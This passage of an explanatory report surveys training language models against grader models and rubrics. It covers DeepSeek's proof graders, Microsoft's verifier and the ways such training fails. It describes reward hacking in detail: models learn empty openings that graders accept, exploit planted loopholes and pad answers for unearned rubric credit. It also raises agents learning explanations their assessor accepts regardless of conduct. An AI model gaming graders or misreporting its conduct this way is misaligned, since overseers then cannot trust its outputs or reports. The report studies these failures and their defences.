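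Under this reward, the grader could receive full reward for correctly scoring a proof 0 even if the error it cited didn't exist. So the mathematicians also scored the grader's criticisms, and DeepSeek used those scores to train a second grader that checks whether each alleged fault is real and serious enough to justify the score. Adding the second grader's assessment to the first grader's reward raised the average quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Those quality figures came from the second grader, so they are less independent than an expert's would be.

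The proof-writing model had to follow each proof with an assessment of its own work. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward, and the honesty and accuracy of the assessment made up the other 24%. A proof that scored zero could therefore still earn up to 0.24 if the model accurately admitted the failure, but it earned nothing if the model claimed the proof was complete. A reward like this could explain why OpenAI's model returned "no answer" on the sixth Olympiad problem, though OpenAI has not said that it used one.

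As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. DeepSeek then ran the grader many times on each new proof and had the second grader check every complaint. If enough of the complaints that came with the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no complaint held up, it received a 1. DeepSeek threw out unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling altogether.

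The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, the same number as OpenAI's model. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 of 120 points, while the best human contestant scored 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs. The scores reflect a long search as well as training, because the model used a lot of computing power when answering. It started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

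DeepSeek's result makes it more plausible that OpenAI used a grader model for the Olympiad, because it shows that the approach can reach the same standard. It provides little evidence about whether any such grader was universal, since DeepSeek's graders judge only mathematical rigour.

### Microsoft's "Universal Verifier"

Microsoft has published a system called the Universal Verifier, which shares only its name with OpenAI's. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which uses the record of an AI agent's actions and screenshots to judge whether the agent has completed a task on the web, such as booking a table. The researchers tested it as a grader but did not train an agent with it.

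The verifier gives a process score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent worked, and an outcome score for whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login page can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. An agent that buys the product but adds a warranty the user didn't request also fails on outcome.

Rosset and colleagues compared the outcome scores with human judgements on 140 sessions labelled by their own experts and 106 labelled by outside contractors. A false positive is a failed session that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a successful one that it rejects. In each cell, the figure for the experts' sessions comes first and the contractors' second:

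| Verifier | Underlying model | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

The 8% is the safer estimate, because Rosset and colleagues had used the 140 sessions to develop the verifier. They credit its design for the improvement over the older verifiers, but the table only partly supports this. Just giving WebVoyager the newer model cut its false positive rate from 45% to 10% on one set and from 60% to 28% on the other. Used as a reward, the Universal Verifier would seldom encourage failure, but it would often withhold credit for good work, because it rejects nearly a third of successful sessions.

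### The grader models behind Grok 4.1

xAI, one of OpenAI's competitors, wrote in its announcement of the commercial model Grok 4.1 that it had used "frontier agentic reasoning models as reward models" to improve style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, which it described as non-verifiable. This closely resembles what The Information reported about OpenAI. In blind comparisons on live traffic in early November 2025, users preferred Grok 4.1 to its predecessor 64.78% of the time, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Hails Major Leap Forward With Grok 4.1 Update*. The comparison covers the whole update, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the graders.

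### What a new subject still needs from people

Models can now write most of the rubrics. In the HealthBench experiment, model-written rubrics did at least as well as the physicians', provided the model had a reference answer to work from. *RUBAS* (2026), which applies rubrics to the safety of AI agents, found that model-written rubrics were generally stricter after people revised them.

The knowledge behind a rubric is harder to replace. Scale AI got it from reference answers, DR Tulu from web searches and DeepSeek from mathematicians' scores. Existing documents can sometimes provide it. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* derives criteria from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, which the judge can consult but the model being trained never sees. Other models can also provide it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its grader on the median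 score that several leading models give for each criterion. This is inexpensive, but the new grader learns any misjudgements those models share.

Fiction has no reference answer. For Rubicon's creative tasks, experts first decided which qualities to reward, then picked examples that had them. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, estimated how much expert attention such a subject needs. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, using the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 in place of a human expert. With Qwen3-8B as the grader and no expert guidance, the model made only 8% of the improvement it made when trained directly on the expert's scores. Rubrics based on the expert's comments raised this to as much as 35% and required about 3,000 expert gradings. At half an hour per story, that would take a human editor 1,500 hours. Training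 the grader on the expert's full written critiques recovered about 80% of the improvement but required more gradings than the rubrics did.

One 2026 project turns writing into a game so that it needs neither rubrics nor a separate judge, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes in *走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？* (2026). Several copies of a model write a story from the same prompt, but one copy, the "spy", receives a version with parts missing. The copies then read all the stories and vote on which one the spy wrote. Software can check the votes because the spy's identity is recorded, and a story that attracts suspicion earns a lower reward. Ten doctoral students compared stories without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred the trained model's to the original's 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on another. The method rewards stories that don't seem to be missing anything,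 which is evidently useful but covers only part of what makes fiction good.

A grader that works in one subject still needs testing in others. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on an easy form of grading, deciding whether a final answer matched a reference answer, with about 4,000 questions in four sciences. One leading specialized grader was right 96% of the time in chemistry and 89% in biology. Its overall accuracy of 89% implies only about 79% in mathematics.

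Building a good grader also takes skill. Microsoft's verifier took an expert three weeks and 32 experiments. An AI agent that started without the expert's prompts reached about 70% of the same quality in a day, and when it started from the expert's best version, it improved that version. The expert and the agent both relied on sessions that people had already labelled. A firm that wanted to train a model on non-compete memos could leave much of the rubric-writing and tuning to AI, but it would need lawyers to mark a set of memos by hand to measure how often the grader was wrong.

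## What training against grader models has achieved, and how it fails

A grader's mistakes matter more in training than in testing. Accepting a bad answer in a test makes one model's score slightly too high, but in training it also makes the model more likely to write similar answers, which gives the grader more chances to repeat the mistake.

### What a false positive rate means for training

Suppose a model writes 1,000 memos on the non-compete clause, 100 of them good, and the grader accepts 90 of the good ones. If the grader's false positive rate is 5%, it also accepts 45 of the 900 bad memos, and 67% of the accepted memos are good. If the rate is 45%, as Microsoft measured for one older verifier, it accepts 405 bad memos, and only 18% of the accepted memos are good. On a harder task, where only 10 of the 1,000 memos are good, even the grader with the 5% rate accepts more than five bad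 memos for every good one.

Whether training works depends on which memos the grader gets wrong, as well as on these shares. A grader with a 45% false positive rate still accepts a good memo twice as often as a bad one. If its mistakes were random, good memos would receive more reward on average and the model would improve, though slowly. Training goes wrong when the mistakes cluster around a feature that the model can learn to produce. If the grader accepts 95% of memos that open with a confident summary of the law, whatever comes next, the model gets more reward for that opening than for good legal work. If few memos open that way before training, the flaw barely affects the measured false positive rate.

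### Empty answers that pass

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because of a flaw in its grader. The grader, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, only had to compare each answer with a reference answer. The trained model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the grader kept accepting.

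The researchers then gave ten empty answers of this kind, such as a blank space or a colon, to a range of graders on five sets of questions. The graders should have rejected every one.

| Grader | Average false positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
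| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A developer who checked only its accuracy on such answers would have missed the flaw.

Retraining the grader, shown in the last row, was the most effective defence. Zhao and colleagues took the opening sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled them as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The added openings included none of the ten test strings, and the grader lost no accuracy on normal answers.

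Other defences were less dependable. When Qwen2.5-72B reasoned in writing and took the majority of five verdicts, its average false positive rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on questions from many subjects, but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on grade-school mathematics. Hiding the question, so that the grader saw only the answer and the reference, cut the grade-school rate to zero. On general reasoning questions, it reduced the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a grader often can't judge those answers without seeing the question.

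### Which flaw a model finds first

A model cannot learn a trick that it never tries, and most models rarely answer a question with a lone colon. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict which tricks a model will learn from each trick's "exposure", the share of the model's answers that use the trick multiplied by the share of those answers that the grader accepts. With 256 answers per training step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step, while one that appears in only 0.3% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times.

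They tested the idea on a small Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They first planted 14 known tricks in its fine-tuning data at different rates, then trained it on mathematics problems against seven graders. The model exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. The trick it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest false positive rate in only six. No trick that started below about two rewards per step took hold.

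When no tricks were planted, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers used any, and the model exploited none of them in 300 training steps. This may be why developers can train against flawed graders for some time without trouble. The result is less reassuring for flaws that match a model's existing habits, such as the padding in OpenAI's medical example, which nobody had to plant because language models already tend to add detail.

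A more accurate grader can be easier to exploit. One grader was more accurate than the model it was built from (0.979 against 0.933), yet the model being trained exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. The more accurate grader also accepted a lone bracket as a correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

In runs with planted tricks, exploitation also happened only on hard problems (12 of 21 runs, versus 0 of 12 on easy problems). This is because the advantage formula gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are accepted. If the grader accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, but if it accepts six, each gets only +0.58. On hard problems, where developers most want a grader's help, a trick is often the only accepted answer in its group, so training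 reinforces it strongly.

When a rule blocks one trick, the model may exploit another. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick and predicted which of the others the model would exploit. They were right in three. Newer graders may be harder to fool in such crude ways, since a 2026 Alibaba model accepted essentially only one of the 14 strings.

### Good marks for worse answers

A model trained with rubrics can earn undeserved credit for answers that look thorough, which are harder to spot than empty ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI ran the most informative experiment on this, described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with answers graded by either GPT-4o mini (the grader from *Rubrics as Rewards*) or GPT-OSS-120B (a stronger open model from OpenAI). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini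 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

On medical answers the model produced before training, GPT-4o mini disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 8%. Training widened the difference between them. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the model's newly gained credit was unearned. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward.

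On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model trained against the weak grader, GPT-4o mini, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though the grader's own scores kept rising. The model trained against GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

In a third of the 53,447 mistakes, the criterion required two things and the grader gave full credit to an answer that had only one. In the non-compete example, a memo that discussed the clause's length but not its territory would get all three points for applying the test. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but never made the required claim. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that a stronger grader of the same kind will make fewer of these mistakes but will still make some.

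A more accurate grader also can't fix an incomplete rubric. When the panel judged with the rubrics, it preferred the answers of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

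Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the rubrics' weighting. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% depended on whether claims were true or faults were absent. A rubric writer can list what a good answer should mention but not every way it could be wrong. The non-compete rubric in the previous section has the same weakness, because a memo that names the right test loses no points for citing invented cases.

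This makes the earlier HealthBench results harder to interpret, because the benchmark gives 76% of its weight to things an answer should contain. Part of the 12-point gain in *Rubrics as Rewards* could therefore come from answers that include more without being better, though the gain on GPQA-Diamond suggests that not all of it does.

The panel's judgments without rubrics are also model opinions. Its members agreed with medical and scientific experts on individual criteria about as often as experts agree with one another, but nobody checked their overall preferences against people's. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per setting, and they found only a correlation between the rubrics' contents and the decline in quality.

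### Defences during training

The experiments support using the strongest affordable grader. In the Scale AI study, a stronger grader sharply reduced undeserved credit and roughly halved the decline in overall quality. Stronger graders cost much more to run, which is partly why weak ones remain common.

Developers can also stop training before the damage outweighs the gains, if they can tell when that is. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second grader. They have the model write answers after seeing the rubric, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. Under the weak grader, they stopped converging partway through training, and in every run they were closest within 100 steps of the panel's best score. But the signal tracks scores against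 the rubric, so it doesn't help when the rubric itself is flawed.

In the short-story experiment described earlier, Ye and Benton repeatedly collected new comments from the expert, a stronger model. When Qwen3-8B trained against its own gradings, the expert at first rated its stories higher, then lower within a few hundred steps. This decline was difficult to reverse, so the researchers checked for it about every 50 steps. Rewriting the rubric helped once. After that, the model quickly reached nearly full marks on each new version, but the expert rated its stories no higher. Retraining the grader on the expert's full written critiques held up better than retraining it on the scores alone. Even training directly on the expert's scores eventually made the stories repetitive, and the researchers had to stop early.

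Others try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training begins. It also describes a complementary method, Rubric Dropout, which omits a random part of the rubric at each step so that the model doesn't always train against the same list. Dropout can't add a criterion that nobody thought of, and repair might do so only if it starts from bad answers that scored well. To study and detect the exploitation that remains, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces an automated detector that looks for signs of exploitation in the model's answers, and a test environment that plants known biases in a grader.

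### GPT-5 and literary nonsense

The best-known suspected case in a commercial model is GPT-5's prose. In August 2025 Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found that GPT-5 wrote fiction full of striking images that meant nothing. He suggested that OpenAI had trained it to score well with other language models, which rated such writing highly.

In March 2026 Heilig reported a test of the second half of that idea, described in *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP story published by The Star. He began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then produced increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate the literary quality of each version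 out of ten, and repeated the tests many times.

The models consistently rated the nonsense above the plain text, even with reasoning switched on. One of the most extreme versions, which includes the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", received a high rating. The Star does not give the scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. When Heilig inserted nonsense into an argument, it also changed how the models assessed the argument, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

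If OpenAI used a grader with these preferences to train a model on fiction, the model would probably learn to write this way, but the test doesn't show that OpenAI did so. GPT-5 might have acquired both its style and its preferences from the same pretraining text. Human raters comparing two stories in a hurry may also have favoured the more ornate one, and a reward model trained on their choices would pass that preference on. Rubicon's trained model came to write similar prose under a rubric that warned against it, which makes Heilig's explanation plausible without confirming it. To test it properly, OpenAI would have to train two copies of one model, one with model judges and one without, and compare their stories.

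Heilig noticed that GPT had begun to label some of his August test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspected that someone at OpenAI had trained it to recognize them. Later versions still praised new nonsense, so if he is right, OpenAI fixed only the model's responses to those particular phrases.

Henry Shevlin, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved, told AFP that the effect can short-circuit a model's judgement but that he wasn't sure people are so different. He said almost any form of reasoning has blind spots and biases. Impressive nonsense surely fools human readers too, but a model in training faces the same grader, with the same blind spot, for thousands of steps. A writer can't rely on one blind spot in this way because human readers differ.

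### Whether progress has spread beyond checkable tasks

These failures would matter less if skills learned on mathematics and code carried over to other work, because developers could then rely less on graders. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in June 2026 that these skills carry over less well to hard-to-verify tasks, and that progress on those tasks may level off at a lower point. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has pointed out that developers must also be able to repeat a task at scale, which a grader doesn't help them do. A model can draft a memo 16 times from the same file, but developers can't rerun a negotiation with a real client that way. They could simulate the client, but the simulation would be useful only to the extent that it was realistic.

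Measured performance on broad work has nevertheless risen fast. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If performance on such work plateaus at a lower level, agents had not reached that level by then, though the best still fell short on nearly six in ten projects.

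The index measures finished work, so it can't show which training method produced the gains. Grader models could have contributed, but so could better pretraining, more computing power per project, better tools and more practice on checkable tasks. Software can also check parts of freelance projects, such as whether a file opens or a drawing has the right dimensions.

If the gains came mostly from training on mathematics and code, skills transfer better than Ord expects. He could still be right about transfer, despite the higher scores, if the gains came mostly from graders and new training tasks. A developer could test which explanation is right by training the same starting model on the same tasks with and without a grader's rewards, then having people judge the results. Published comparisons of this kind involve small models and a few subjects.

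### Reviewing research and judging conduct

Much AI safety work depends on judgement, such as deciding whether a research plan would test what it is supposed to test, or whether an agent behaved acceptably during a long task. Experts are scarce and these reviews are slow, so a good grader would help a great deal.

Ye and Benton tried the first kind of task. Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the best first experiment for proposals in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, and Claude Opus 4.5 served as the expert. Training against Haiku's own gradings, and stopping when the expert's scores began to fall, achieved 39% of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. Using rubrics based on the expert's comments did no better. Retraining the grader on the expert's full critiques achieved the full improvement with a tenth as many expert gradings. This is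 encouraging, but the plans improved by the standards of Opus, and a human researcher might not agree that they were better.

A model trained to satisfy a reviewer of research could repeat the pattern from the Scale AI experiment by writing plans that cover more points but contain more errors. Such a plan may look like an improvement to a busy reader. Shevlin gave the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions with little human oversight, which he called "ripe for exploitation". An agent trained on assessments of its conduct could likewise learn to write explanations that its assessor accepts, whatever it had done.

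The researchers who caught graders failing all had some independent way to notice. Zhao and colleagues saw answers shrink to a few words, Lyu and colleagues had an answer key that the model never saw, and Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger models. A company reviewing the safety work of its most capable model has neither an answer key nor a stronger model. It has to rely on experts to read a sample of the work closely, which takes up time the grader was supposed to save.
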